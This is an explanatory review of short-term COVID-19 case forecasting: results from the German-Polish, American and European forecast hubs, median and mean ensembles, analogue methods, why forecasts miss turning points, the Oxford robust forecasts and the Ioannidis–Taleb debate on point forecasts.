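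Other teams' forecasts for Germany on 19 October ranged from a return to the low counts of earlier weeks to exponential growth. Bracher and colleagues found no clear advantage for any type of model, but one entry, which averaged forecasts that people drew in a web application, did well just after the trend changed. Unlike a model of past counts, people can account for a newly announced lockdown before it shows up in the counts.

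### Taking the median of many forecasts

The last row of the table shows an ensemble, a forecast that combines those of several models. The German and Polish hub used a median ensemble, which takes the middle of the models' values for each quantile, such as the upper limit of the 95 percent interval.

One faulty model can badly distort a mean ensemble but has little effect on a median ensemble. If five models give upper limits of 12,000, 13,000, 15,000, 16,000 and 90,000 cases for the same week, the median is 15,000 and the mean is 29,200. However, a median ensemble's forecast distribution occasionally has an odd shape. In the median ensemble's forecast for Poland on 2 November, the 25 percent quantile and the median were nearly identical, which put a quarter of the probability in a very narrow range of counts.

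The ensemble was the best forecast in the table, but a mechanistic model from Frankfurt did better for Germany one week ahead, with an average WIS of 5,709 compared with the ensemble's 8,094. Choosing the Frankfurt model would have required knowing in October that it would do well, and rankings changed from week to week. Bracher and colleagues tried giving more weight to models with good recent scores and found no systematic benefit.

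The ensemble included the exponential smoothing baseline in most weeks because it performed about as well as the teams' models. Its wide intervals may have helped by offsetting the overconfidence of the other models. A model that is a poor choice on its own can therefore still improve a combined forecast.

### The American hub

The American hub is a much larger test. Between July 2020 and December 2021, 67 teams submitted almost 15 million case forecasts to it. Lopez and colleagues analysed 9.7 million of these, which looked one to four weeks ahead. They kept only teams that had submitted forecasts for at least half of the weeks. State-level forecasts also had to cover at least 50 states and territories, and county-level forecasts at least 75 percent of counties.

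Only seven of the 22 models beat the last-value baseline for the states, and 11 did for the country as a whole. Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline, but they write in their discussion that few teams did, which fits these numbers better. Some of the models that failed to beat the baseline used data on hospital admissions, demographics or people's movements, so extra data did not guarantee a better forecast.

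Most models had lower (better) relative WIS for the nation than for states, and for large counties than for small ones. The hub's median ensemble was an exception, with nearly the same relative WIS at every scale. Relative WIS divides a model's error by the baseline's error in the same place, so differences in case counts alone don't explain the pattern. Where there are few cases, random variation obscures the trend, and a forecast that repeats the last value is harder to beat. This is a problem for ARIMA models fitted to a single province, because local decisions need local forecasts.

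Nearly all the models' prediction intervals were too narrow. Across the study, one model's 95 percent intervals contained only 23 percent of outcomes, and no model's 50 percent intervals contained more than 36 percent at any scale. Coverage was worst during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when the 95 percent intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. Even the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95 percent intervals contained fewer than half in November 2020.

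The baseline did better than most teams while cases were rising or falling, even though it always forecasts no change and so should do worst when cases change quickly. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider intervals. Forecasts of an increase were most common in weeks that turned out to be peaks.

The entry LNQ-ens1 had the best scores by most measures and was the only one whose 95 percent intervals contained at least 90 percent of outcomes at every scale. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights that its team set by hand each week based on the previous week's results. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before Delta, so its forecasts were not scored on the two waves that worsened the other entries' scores most. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the data, the models or the weighting explained its success, because teams described their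 methods only briefly.

The US CDC published the ensemble's case forecasts on its website from August 2020 to December 2021. The last set, published as Omicron spread, had the highest average WIS of the whole period, and in most places the actual count fell outside the 95 percent interval at every horizon from one to four weeks. Lopez and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on case forecasts alone, and suggest reading them alongside hospital and death data and estimates of current transmission.

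Forecasts of deaths did better. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so reported cases provide an early signal, and no equally good signal exists for cases. Hospital admissions also follow cases, and Lopez and colleagues cite French admission forecasts that performed well. A newer COVID-19 hub that CDC opened in late 2024 collects forecasts of weekly hospital admissions instead of reported cases. Admissions also depend much less on testing, a dependence that became a serious problem for case counts as people began to test themselves at home.

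### The European hub

The European hub used the same format for 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 29 models and the hub's ensemble over the year from March 2021, which included both Delta and Omicron.

For cases and deaths together, the individual models' scores had a median relative WIS of 1.04 (interquartile range 0.82 to 1.36), so more than half were worse than the baseline's. The ensemble's median was 0.71, and it beat 83 percent of the individual models' case scores. Its relative WIS rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, so its lead over the baseline shrank with the horizon. The ensemble's case intervals had about the right coverage one week ahead but were increasingly overconfident at longer horizons.

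Masaryk University in Brno entered an ARIMA model, which makes this hub the most direct test of the method. Sherratt and colleagues summarise the individual models as a group in their main results and do not rank them by name, so the position of the ARIMA entry is unclear. As a rough guide, a typical entry was about as accurate as repeating the last value, and only a quarter of the scores were more than 18 percent better.

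*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on forecast accuracy*, by Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, compared types of model using forecasts from 47 models in the same hub. It adjusted the scores for the country, date, horizon and state of the epidemic, which matters because teams chose which countries and weeks to forecast. After the adjustment, the differences between statistical, mechanistic and other models were minimal. Models built for one country did slightly better than those covering several.

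The European results also show how much the method of combining forecasts can matter. The hub used the mean until July 2021, when the organisers switched to the median because some highly anomalous forecasts had made the ensemble's intervals extremely wide. Sherratt and colleagues later recalculated both ensembles for the whole year. The two ensembles' error ratios for cases, where 1 equals the baseline, were as follows.

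| Ensemble | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Median | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The mean and median errors are nearly the same for the first two weeks. By the fourth week, the mean is worse than for repeating the last value, while the median is still 22 percent better. Extrapolating growth for four weeks can produce enormous case counts, so a few extremely high forecasts probably raise the mean error at that horizon.

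These scores leave out some difficult weeks. Sherratt and colleagues removed forecasts for any week whose count later changed by more than 5 percent, and for the week after it. Bosse and colleagues, who used the hub's forecasts over a longer period, removed an average of 12 of 92 weeks of case data per country as anomalies. Excluding these weeks is fair when comparing models, but health ministries had to use the forecasts in those weeks too.

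### How many models are enough

A hub depends on volunteers, so its organisers need to know how many models make a good ensemble. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (November 2026) tested this on the European hub's forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. It built ensembles from every combination of available models that had enough weeks in common. Eight models, for example, give 70 ensembles of four.

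Ensembles of four or more models beat the last-value baseline with few exceptions. Most of the improvement came between two and four models, after which the average score levelled off or improved slowly. The difference between the best and worst ensembles of a given size also shrank as ensembles grew, so the choice of models mattered less.

Diminishing returns are what one would expect from models that make similar mistakes. Suppose all the models have the same typical error and any two of them have errors with a correlation of 0.5. Averaging k models multiplies the typical error by √(0.5 + 0.5/k). This is 0.87 for two models, 0.79 for four and 0.75 for eight, and it never goes below 0.71. Four models already give most of the available improvement. (The calculation is for a mean, but a median behaves similarly when no model is wildly off.)

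The study also tested combining only the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, chosen again each week. These combinations were about as accurate as combining all the models, better in some countries and worse in others. Good scores in one month did not reliably predict good scores in the next. Only forecasts of Polish cases improved consistently, and the researchers suspect that was chance. They recommend collecting around four to six models and taking the unweighted median of their forecasts.

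Combining different types of model had no clear advantage over combining models of the same type. This result does not show that a researcher would get the same benefit from four ARIMA models with slightly different orders, because the hub's pool included no near-identical models. According to the study, adding some might make an ensemble worse. Four versions of ARIMA(p,2,q) fitted to the same counts would all continue in a straight line and miss the same turning point.

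### Matching the present to other epidemics

Some newer methods make less use of a region's own history. The method of analogues, first used in meteorology, searches a library of past series for stretches that resemble the region's last few weeks and bases its forecast on what followed them. ACTS, a neural network from Jin, Wang and Yan, works on the same principle. Zhao and colleagues later compared it with seasonal ARIMA.

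Morel, Morel and Alvarez (2023), in *Learning from the past*, did this without a neural network. Their library has 27,418 stretches of 56 days from 61 countries and world regions, with noise and weekly patterns removed. To make a forecast, they rescale the target's last 28 days and find the 121 stretches whose first 28 days are most similar. The comparison gives recent days more weight, and the oldest day counts about 28 percent as much as the latest. The forecast for each of the next 28 days is the median of the 121 stretches on the corresponding day.

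They report that the method compares favourably with the models in the European hub, but they also show its limits. For France, Britain and the United States in May 2022, the closest matches included the start of the Omicron wave in Romania, Hungary and Italy a few months earlier, when cases grew very fast. Two epidemics can look the same for four weeks and then diverge, and the 28 days of data before the forecast origin don't contain the information needed to tell them apart, whether the forecaster uses analogues or ARIMA.

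The method also can't produce forecasts until it has a library to search. Morel and colleagues began collecting each country's stretches 150 days into its epidemic, which would have been too late for the first wave. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, avoided the wait by simulating the library. They ran a simple mechanistic model with many rates of infection and recovery, joined several outbreaks together to make multiple waves, and added noise. Each infected person infects between about 1.1 and about 19 others, depending on the simulated disease.

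The method compares the last five weekly counts with a library of 18,387 simulated stretches and forecasts the median continuation of the closest 4,422. The comparison uses week-to-week changes, much as an ARIMA model does after differencing. Because the forecast draws on nearly a quarter of the library, it averages over many loosely similar epidemics, which should make it conservative. The intervals are instead based on the size of the method's own recent errors, calculated separately for each horizon.

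Murph and colleagues tested the method on weekly cases in US states from August 2020 to March 2023, using the counts as they stood on each forecast date. The method had a lower average WIS than 76 percent of the hub's models on the weeks and states they shared. It also beat at least half of a group of ten models that had roughly matched or beaten the baseline.

The 76 percent is weaker evidence than the result against the ten stronger models, because beating most hub models isn't hard. In the evaluation by Lopez and colleagues, a baseline that repeats last week's number beat 15 of the 22 models (68 percent) for the states. The two studies cover different periods and sets of models, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Murph and colleagues also averaged the WIS in cases, which gives most weight to large states and the winter peaks.

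Their test was also retrospective, and they acknowledge the advantages this gave them. They tuned the method only on simulated data, but they could see how it performed on the real counts during development, which teams that entered the hub in 2020 could not. They also had far more time than the teams that submitted forecasts every week during the pandemic.

The intervals had roughly the right coverage, unlike those of most of the hub's models, but the early ones were very wide. For California in late July 2020, the upper limit four weeks ahead was more than 350,000 cases a week, when the state was reporting well under 100,000. Murph and colleagues defend the width by noting that California reported 852,280 cases in one week during the Omicron wave. That week came almost a year and a half later, with a far more contagious variant, so it is weak evidence of what was likely in August 2020.

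The method is fast enough to add to an existing ensemble, which Murph and colleagues suggest as a next step. Once the library was built, generating all 23,068 forecasts in their study took about 15 minutes on 50 processors.

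## Why short epidemic series mislead at turning points

A turning point is a date when new cases stop rising or stop falling. Most case forecasts extend the recent trend, so they miss turning points unless the forecaster has other information.

### One series, two outcomes

Suppose a region reports 1,000, 1,300, 1,690 and 2,197 new cases in four successive weeks, an increase of 30 percent a week. The authorities then impose restrictions, and new cases fall by 20 percent a week. Four weeks later the region reports 2,197 × 0.8⁴, or about 900 cases. Continuing the earlier growth would have given a forecast of 2,197 × 1.3⁴, or about 6,275, which is about seven times the actual count. The last-value baseline of 2,197 is 2.4 times the actual count.

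If there are no restrictions and growth continues, the trend forecast is exactly right and the baseline misses almost two-thirds of the cases.

| Forecast for four weeks ahead | Error if cases fall to 900 | Error if cases rise to 6,275 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend continued (6,275) | 5,375 too high | none |
| Last value repeated (2,197) | 1,297 too high | 4,078 too low |

The four counts are the same in both cases, so they can't show which forecast to prefer. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the baseline has the lower expected absolute error when the chance of a reversal is above one half, and the trend does when it is below. The forecaster has to estimate that chance from other information, such as news of a planned lockdown.

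If cases rise 30% a week and then start falling 20% a week, a forecast that continues the earlier trend will be too high. The ratio of forecast to actual cases is multiplied by 1.3/0.8, or 1.625, every week, so the forecast is 1.6 times the actual count after one week, 2.6 times after two and 4.3 times after three.

### Why early counts do not show the peak

Even an epidemic that follows a smooth S-shaped curve gives almost no early sign of its peak. The standard example is the logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential curve and levels off at a final total. At any moment, it is below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the final total that the region has already reached.

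Two regions could each have 2,000 cumulative cases and initial growth of 30 percent a week, but one could end with 100,000 cases and the other with a million. At 2,000 cases, the first would be 2 percent below the exponential curve and the second 0.2 percent below it, a difference that a few late laboratory reports could hide. Yet new cases would peak after about 15 weeks in the first region and about 24 weeks in the second.

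A model can still produce a peak date from such data, but the date comes mostly from the model's form. For example, a log-quadratic curve fitted to slowing growth always has a peak, whether or not the epidemic is about to peak.

### Castro and colleagues on Spain's first wave

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether a mechanistic model does better. They added a group for people in confinement to the standard model of susceptible, infected and removed people. Each day a share q of the people who mix freely goes into confinement, and a share p of those in confinement goes back to mixing because they have essential jobs or break the rules.

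In the long run, a share p/(p+q) of the susceptible population still mixes. The lockdown controls the epidemic only if R₀ × p/(p+q) is below 1, where R₀ is the number of people each infected person infects at the start. Otherwise growth slows for a while and then settles at a lower exponential rate. The curve bends downward in both cases, so the bend does not show that the lockdown will control the epidemic.

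In Spain, schools closed on 11 March 2020 and a strict lockdown began on 14 March. A model fitted to the country's active cases (people with a confirmed infection who had not yet recovered or died) from 1 to 29 March matched the data well, but it gave only a 26 percent chance that cases would peak under those measures. The 95 percent interval ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth.

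A small change in p shows why. With their typical estimates (an infection rate of 0.425 a day, a removal rate of 0.021, q of 0.062 and p of 0.007), active cases eventually grow by about 2.2 percent a day. If p is 0.002 instead, active cases peak 62 days after the start of confinement and then decline. On day 18, the last day of the data, active cases in the two versions differ by less than 8 percent.

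Spain's active cases peaked around 18 April. This does not prove the forecast wrong, since an outcome with a 26 percent chance is not rare. Spain also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the conditions behind the forecast had changed.

The end of the epidemic was still hard to predict after the peak. With data up to 9 May, estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on the end of October.

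Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with simulated counts that contained no errors, and many different futures still fitted the growth phase. They conclude that better data are necessary but not sufficient, and that more data do not always reduce the uncertainty. However, their fitting method assumes some scatter in the counts even when there is none, roughly 3 percent with a month of data. The test therefore shows only that errors of a few percent are enough to leave the outcome uncertain. Real case counts have larger errors, so the conclusion still holds in practice.

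Their result applies to forecasters who have only the case series and broad assumptions about the disease. It leaves open whether someone with good information about upcoming restrictions could do better.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

*An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* points out that a curve fitted during a lockdown should not be expected to hold once the lockdown ends. People also change their behaviour without government orders, sometimes because of a forecast. Forecasts can affect policy too. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic*, attribute Britain's switch from mitigation to lockdown in March 2020 to an alarming scenario from Imperial College London. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* describes predictions, behaviour and the epidemic as evolving together, so a dire prediction can reduce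 the case counts it predicted.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo conclude in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that nobody can judge a single point forecast of a fat-tailed variable by its later accuracy. Their example is a June 2020 warning by Anthony Fauci, the leading US government infectious disease expert, that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They read the warning as a signal of what could happen without action.

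Lockdowns can be used to excuse any forecast that is too high. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, call it their "worst nightmare" that scientists might credit lockdowns with the whole gap between predictions and outcomes. A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by stating in advance what the forecast assumes, for example that cases will reach 6,275 if people's contacts stay at this week's level. Others can then check the forecast in places where contacts did stay at that level.

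Lockdowns and voluntary changes in behavior made the regional forecasts less accurate, but in most of the studies the forecasts probably did little to cause those changes, because few people can have changed their plans in response to an ARIMA forecast for a single province.

### New variants and full laboratories

A new variant can turn a decline into a rise without any change in behaviour. Suppose a region has 10,000 weekly cases, 9,800 from an old variant shrinking by 20 percent a week and 200 from a new one growing by 30 percent a week. Total cases keep falling for eight weeks, to about 3,275, and then rise.

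After four weeks the total is about 4,585, having just fallen by 16 percent in a week. Extrapolating that decline gives about 2,300 cases four weeks later, 30 percent below the actual number. But the new variant now causes one case in eight, so a forecaster who knew that share and both growth rates could have predicted the rebound. Turning points like this are therefore easier to predict than those caused by a sudden policy change, provided laboratories sequence enough samples.

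A limit on testing can create a false turning point. Suppose laboratories can run at most 50,000 tests a week and 10 percent come back positive, giving 5,000 cases. The next week infections double, and twice as many people want a test. If the laboratories are already at capacity and the share of positives stays the same, the region still reports 5,000 cases. If laboratories test the sickest people first, the share of positives rises and so does the count, but more slowly than infections.

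The share of positive tests is a useful warning. In Poland it rose continuously in early 2021 and peaked at 33 percent (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*).

### The Alpha rebound of early 2021

Their paper reports the second part of the pre-registered German and Polish study, which covered twelve weekly rounds of forecasts from 11 January to 29 March 2021. Restrictions were fairly stable, unlike in the previous autumn, and cases rose or fell for weeks at a time. The average weighted interval score (WIS) for new cases was as follows.

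| Forecast | Germany, 1 week | Germany, 2 weeks | Poland, 1 week | Poland, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 7,953 | 17,330 | 9,736 | 22,709 |
| Exponential smoothing | 10,281 | 22,026 | 7,787 | 21,510 |
| Latest growth continued | 5,715 | 14,679 | 5,992 | 22,165 |
| Median of the teams' forecasts | 4,660 | 12,734 | 4,403 | 16,241 |

In every column, the baseline that continues the latest growth beat the one that repeats the last value, by 28 percent one week ahead in Germany but by only 2 percent two weeks ahead in Poland. The first baseline extends the growth only if the last three counts all rose or all fell, and otherwise predicts no change.

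These averages include a turning point that most models missed. German cases had been falling, but the more contagious Alpha variant was spreading, and total cases began to rise again in late February. In early February people were publicly discussing a possible rebound, but few German regions were sequencing enough samples to show when it would start. Most models forecast a rise only once it was visible in the counts.

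Two models of German cases began treating the variants separately on 1 March. Within a week, one of them went from the most optimistic forecast to the most pessimistic.

On 15 February, another model correctly predicted an upturn. It extends the growth in each county and adds up the results, so it may have picked up early increases in a few states such as Thuringia. It would have ranked first if the models were judged only on the late-February rebound, but it had also predicted upturns earlier in the decline that never came. Over the twelve weeks, its one-week-ahead WIS for Germany was 56 percent higher than the last-value baseline's, and its 95 percent intervals contained three of twelve outcomes.

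In Poland the third wave peaked in the week ending 3 April. Most models and the ensemble forecast a continued rise. Two Polish models that simulate individual people predicted the downturn, because their teams had expected the government to tighten restrictions on 27 March and thought the season might help too. Two weeks ahead, one of these models had a WIS of 11,380, 30 percent better than the ensemble's. Its team had information not in the case series, so its success does not contradict Castro and colleagues.

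Even so, a rule that works for one peak may fail at the next. German cases peaked a few weeks later, and many models overshot again. Bracher and colleagues write that the causes of that downturn remain poorly understood, since the new federal restrictions came too late to be the only cause.

Across both parts of the study, the ensemble did not beat the last-value baseline for cases three and four weeks ahead. Its 95 percent intervals for four weeks ahead contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. The American hub had similar trouble and temporarily stopped publishing ensemble case forecasts beyond one week.

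### The British peak of July 2021

People who follow the news might predict a peak better than a model does. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, tested this with a public competition from 24 May to 16 August 2021. Ninety participants, including 21 self-described experts, forecast weekly cases up to four weeks ahead. They could draw a forecast of cases or forecast the number of people each infected person would infect, which a model then converted into cases.

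Cases rose rapidly until 17 July as the Delta variant spread. The participants and the European hub's ensemble all forecast too few cases during the rise. They then overshot the peak and forecast far too many cases for three weeks.

The worst errors came from forecasts made on 19 July for the week ending 31 July. Britain lifted its last restrictions on 19 July, which was a good reason to expect more cases. Background knowledge was misleading here, although it had helped the two Polish teams in March.

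Two weeks ahead, the 90 percent intervals of both the hub ensemble and the combined human forecast contained 69 percent of outcomes. The experts' intervals were better, containing 77 percent of outcomes compared with 54 percent for the other participants, but the two groups had almost the same average WIS.

Which forecast looked better depended on the scale. On the natural scale, the combined human forecast was 5 percent worse than the hub ensemble, because the ensemble's lower forecasts overshot the peak by less. On the logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the underestimated rise, the human forecast was 9 percent better. The comparison covers only 13 forecast dates and one large peak, so neither difference means much.

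### Remedies and their price

A model fitted only to recent data responds to a change sooner. In the first example, new cases fall to 1,758 in the first week of decline. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all five counts still rises by 18 percent a week, and when refitted each week to all the counts so far, it does not slope downward until the fourth week of decline. A forecaster who uses only the last two counts gets the new trend right immediately.

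Forecasts based on fewer weeks are more sensitive to noise. If each weekly count scatters by about 10 percent around a steady trend, a forecast four weeks ahead from the last two counts is typically wrong by a factor of 1.9, compared with about 1.13 for a line fitted to eight weeks.

Damping the trend, which means reducing the forecast growth each week, limits the worst error but loses accuracy when growth continues. If growth on the logarithmic scale shrinks by a fifth each week, the forecast four weeks ahead is about 4,080 instead of 6,275. This is 4.5 times too high if cases start to fall and 35 percent too low if they keep growing at the same rate.

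Wider intervals are more honest about the uncertainty. In the American growth phases, where Lopez and colleagues found that 95 percent intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes, they would clearly have helped. Compare two 80 percent intervals for the same region. The first runs from 5,000 to 7,500 around the trend forecast, and the second from 900 to 6,300 around the last value. Their WIS would be:

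| Interval | Cases fall to 900 | Cases rise to 6,275 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 7,500, median 6,275 | 4,690 | 170 |
| 900 to 6,300, median 2,197 | 790 | 1,720 |

The wide interval has the better expected score when the chance of a reversal is above about 28 percent. But a range of 900 to 6,300 gives a hospital little help in deciding how many beds to prepare.

Conditional scenarios give that hospital more useful numbers, about 900 cases if restrictions cut contacts and about 6,275 if nothing changes. They don't predict which will happen. They are also hard to score, because only one condition can come true, and rarely exactly as described.

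### The Oxford forecasts

Castle, Doornik and Hendry are economists at Oxford who had worked for years on forecasting after sudden shifts. They began to publish forecasts of cumulative cases and deaths on 20 March 2020 and usually updated them every other day. They call their method "robust", by which they mean that it should not keep making the same error after a shift. It works in three steps:

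1. Take the logarithm of the cumulative count (plus 1) and split the series into overlapping windows. In each window, allow the trend to bend on any date, and let an algorithm keep only the bends that the data support. The average across windows is the estimated trend.
2. Forecast the trend twice, once with a cautious method built for economic data and once by applying the same method to the daily changes in the trend, which extends growth much more strongly. The average of the two is the damped forecast.
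3. Forecast the remaining irregular part separately and combine it with the trend.

They also publish the average of eight forecasts, made with two versions of the trend and four successive end dates, shifted to start at the latest count. A large gap between this average and the main forecast can indicate a recent change.

The forecasts predict the next reported counts under whatever counting rules apply. If a country suddenly adds care-home cases, the next forecast will be wrong, but Castle, Doornik and Hendry explain in a blog post that later forecasts quickly recover.

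Early forecasts were good. On 17 March, when the latest British total was 1,543 cases, the forecasters predicted that it would reach 10,000 around 25 or 26 March. It was 9,529 on the 25th and 11,658 on the 26th. But growth was steady during this period. For China, where the first wave was over, the same method forecast too many cases, and the forecasters warned that it would overshoot whenever growth slowed.

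The forecasters therefore changed their method at that stage, using a shorter sample and adding scenarios based on the shape of China's epidemic, where about two-thirds of confirmed cases came after the peak. These scenarios give the forecast information about the decline that a country's own early data lack, but they assume that other countries will decline as China did.

Castle and colleagues compared their forecasts with those of an Imperial College group that combined several epidemiological models. The comparison used 104 forecasts of weekly deaths, which are easier to predict than cases.

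| Week ending | Imperial, average error | Oxford, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 April 2020 | 1,072 | 629 |
| 11 April | 1,912 | 661 |
| 18 April | 372 | 372 |
| 25 April | 946 | 950 |

The Oxford forecasts were much better than Imperial's until 11 April. After that, the average errors were practically equal, though Oxford's were slightly smaller in percentage terms. A few large errors account for much of the early gap. For example, Imperial forecast 13,900 deaths in Britain for the week ending 11 April, Oxford forecast 8,457, and 5,562 people died. The comparison has no last-value baseline, so it does not show whether either method was worth using. In the abstract of the journal version, *Short-term forecasting of the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Doornik, Castle and Hendry claim only to have outperformed some epidemiological models in the earlier stages of the pandemic.

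Castle and colleagues also compared their case forecasts for Britain with those of a simple mechanistic model fitted to the same counts from 20 March to 5 April. The mechanistic forecasts were of little use for predicting the next few days. Castle and colleagues accept that their own method cannot produce an S-shaped curve over a long horizon, though it will follow a slowdown once one begins.

The intervals were less successful. Castle and colleagues narrowed them after judging them far too wide. The new 80 percent intervals contained only 60 percent of the outcomes in the comparison with Imperial, whose 95 percent intervals contained 65 percent.

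### Ioannidis and Taleb on point forecasts

In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters invited two prominent critics of COVID-19 forecasting to debate each other: John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, and Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks. The institute's *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) reports that both thought COVID-19 forecasting had failed. Ioannidis thought forecasts were necessary but had been unreliable and too pessimistic, while Taleb objected to using single-number forecasts at all for decisions about the pandemic.

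Ioannidis and colleagues give examples of COVID-19 forecasts that were far too high. A Massachusetts General Hospital model predicted that more than 23,000 people could die within a month if Georgia lifted its restrictions, and 896 did. New York's governor cited projections of up to 140,000 hospital beds, but the state had 18,569 people in hospital when the number of intensive-care patients first fell. Ioannidis and colleagues blame poor data, wrong assumptions, secrecy and a narrow focus on COVID-19 deaths. They recommend forecasting full distributions, sharing code and data, checking models continuously, and counting the harms of lockdowns as well. Small errors in an exponent also produce large errors in the forecast, a problem they consider impossible to fix.

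Ioannidis and colleagues made a turning-point error in one of their own examples of failed forecasts. In June 2020 Ashish Jha, of the Harvard Global Health Institute, said that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September, with 800 to 1,000 people dying each day. They listed this forecast as a failure because daily deaths had dropped to about 600 within two weeks, and left the September total to fill in later. Deaths rose again in the summer, and the country passed 200,000 in late September.

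Taleb and colleagues argue that a point forecast of a pandemic is uninformative even if it comes true, because pandemic deaths are fat-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for most of the total. In an earlier study of 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent below 1. The theoretical average is then infinite, so an average over past events never converges, however many there are.

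Growth-rate errors can produce the same kind of tail. If cases multiply by e^(rt) over t weeks, and the uncertain rate r follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the multiplier has a tail exponent of 1/(mt). With m = 0.262, which corresponds to growth of 30 percent a week, the exponent is 0.95 after four weeks and the multiplier's average is infinite. This calculation puts no limit on growth rates or cases. A region's weekly cases cannot exceed its population by much, so their average is finite, but it can still depend heavily on a few extreme possibilities.

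Taleb and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a reason to act early, with traveller quarantines, masks and limits on large gatherings, because waiting for better data is a mistake when the worst outcome is ruinous. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that they too supported a short initial lockdown but object to prolonging it after better data arrive. They also ask which extreme to prepare for, since there is always a worse one with a smaller probability, and want the extreme harms of lockdowns to be considered too.

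They also object that the 72 epidemics are the famous ones, and that thousands of others with more than 1,000 deaths may have gone unrecorded. Taleb and colleagues answer that random subsets of 30 epidemics give similar exponents. That shows that the estimate doesn't depend on a few particular epidemics, but it can't show what the full list omits. Missing small outbreaks would matter less for the tail than for the chance that a new outbreak reaches it, and COVID-19 had already reached it by June 2020.

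The two sides disagree less about point forecasts than they appear to. Ioannidis and colleagues say that serious modellers never summarise a skewed distribution with a single number. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Taleb and colleagues think distributional forecasts are even harder than that, because a distribution built from past observations leaves out extremes that have not happened yet. The hubs' case intervals had this weakness when Omicron arrived. But the range of plausible outcomes is much smaller for the next week's cases in a single region, and forecasters can test their distributions against new counts every week.
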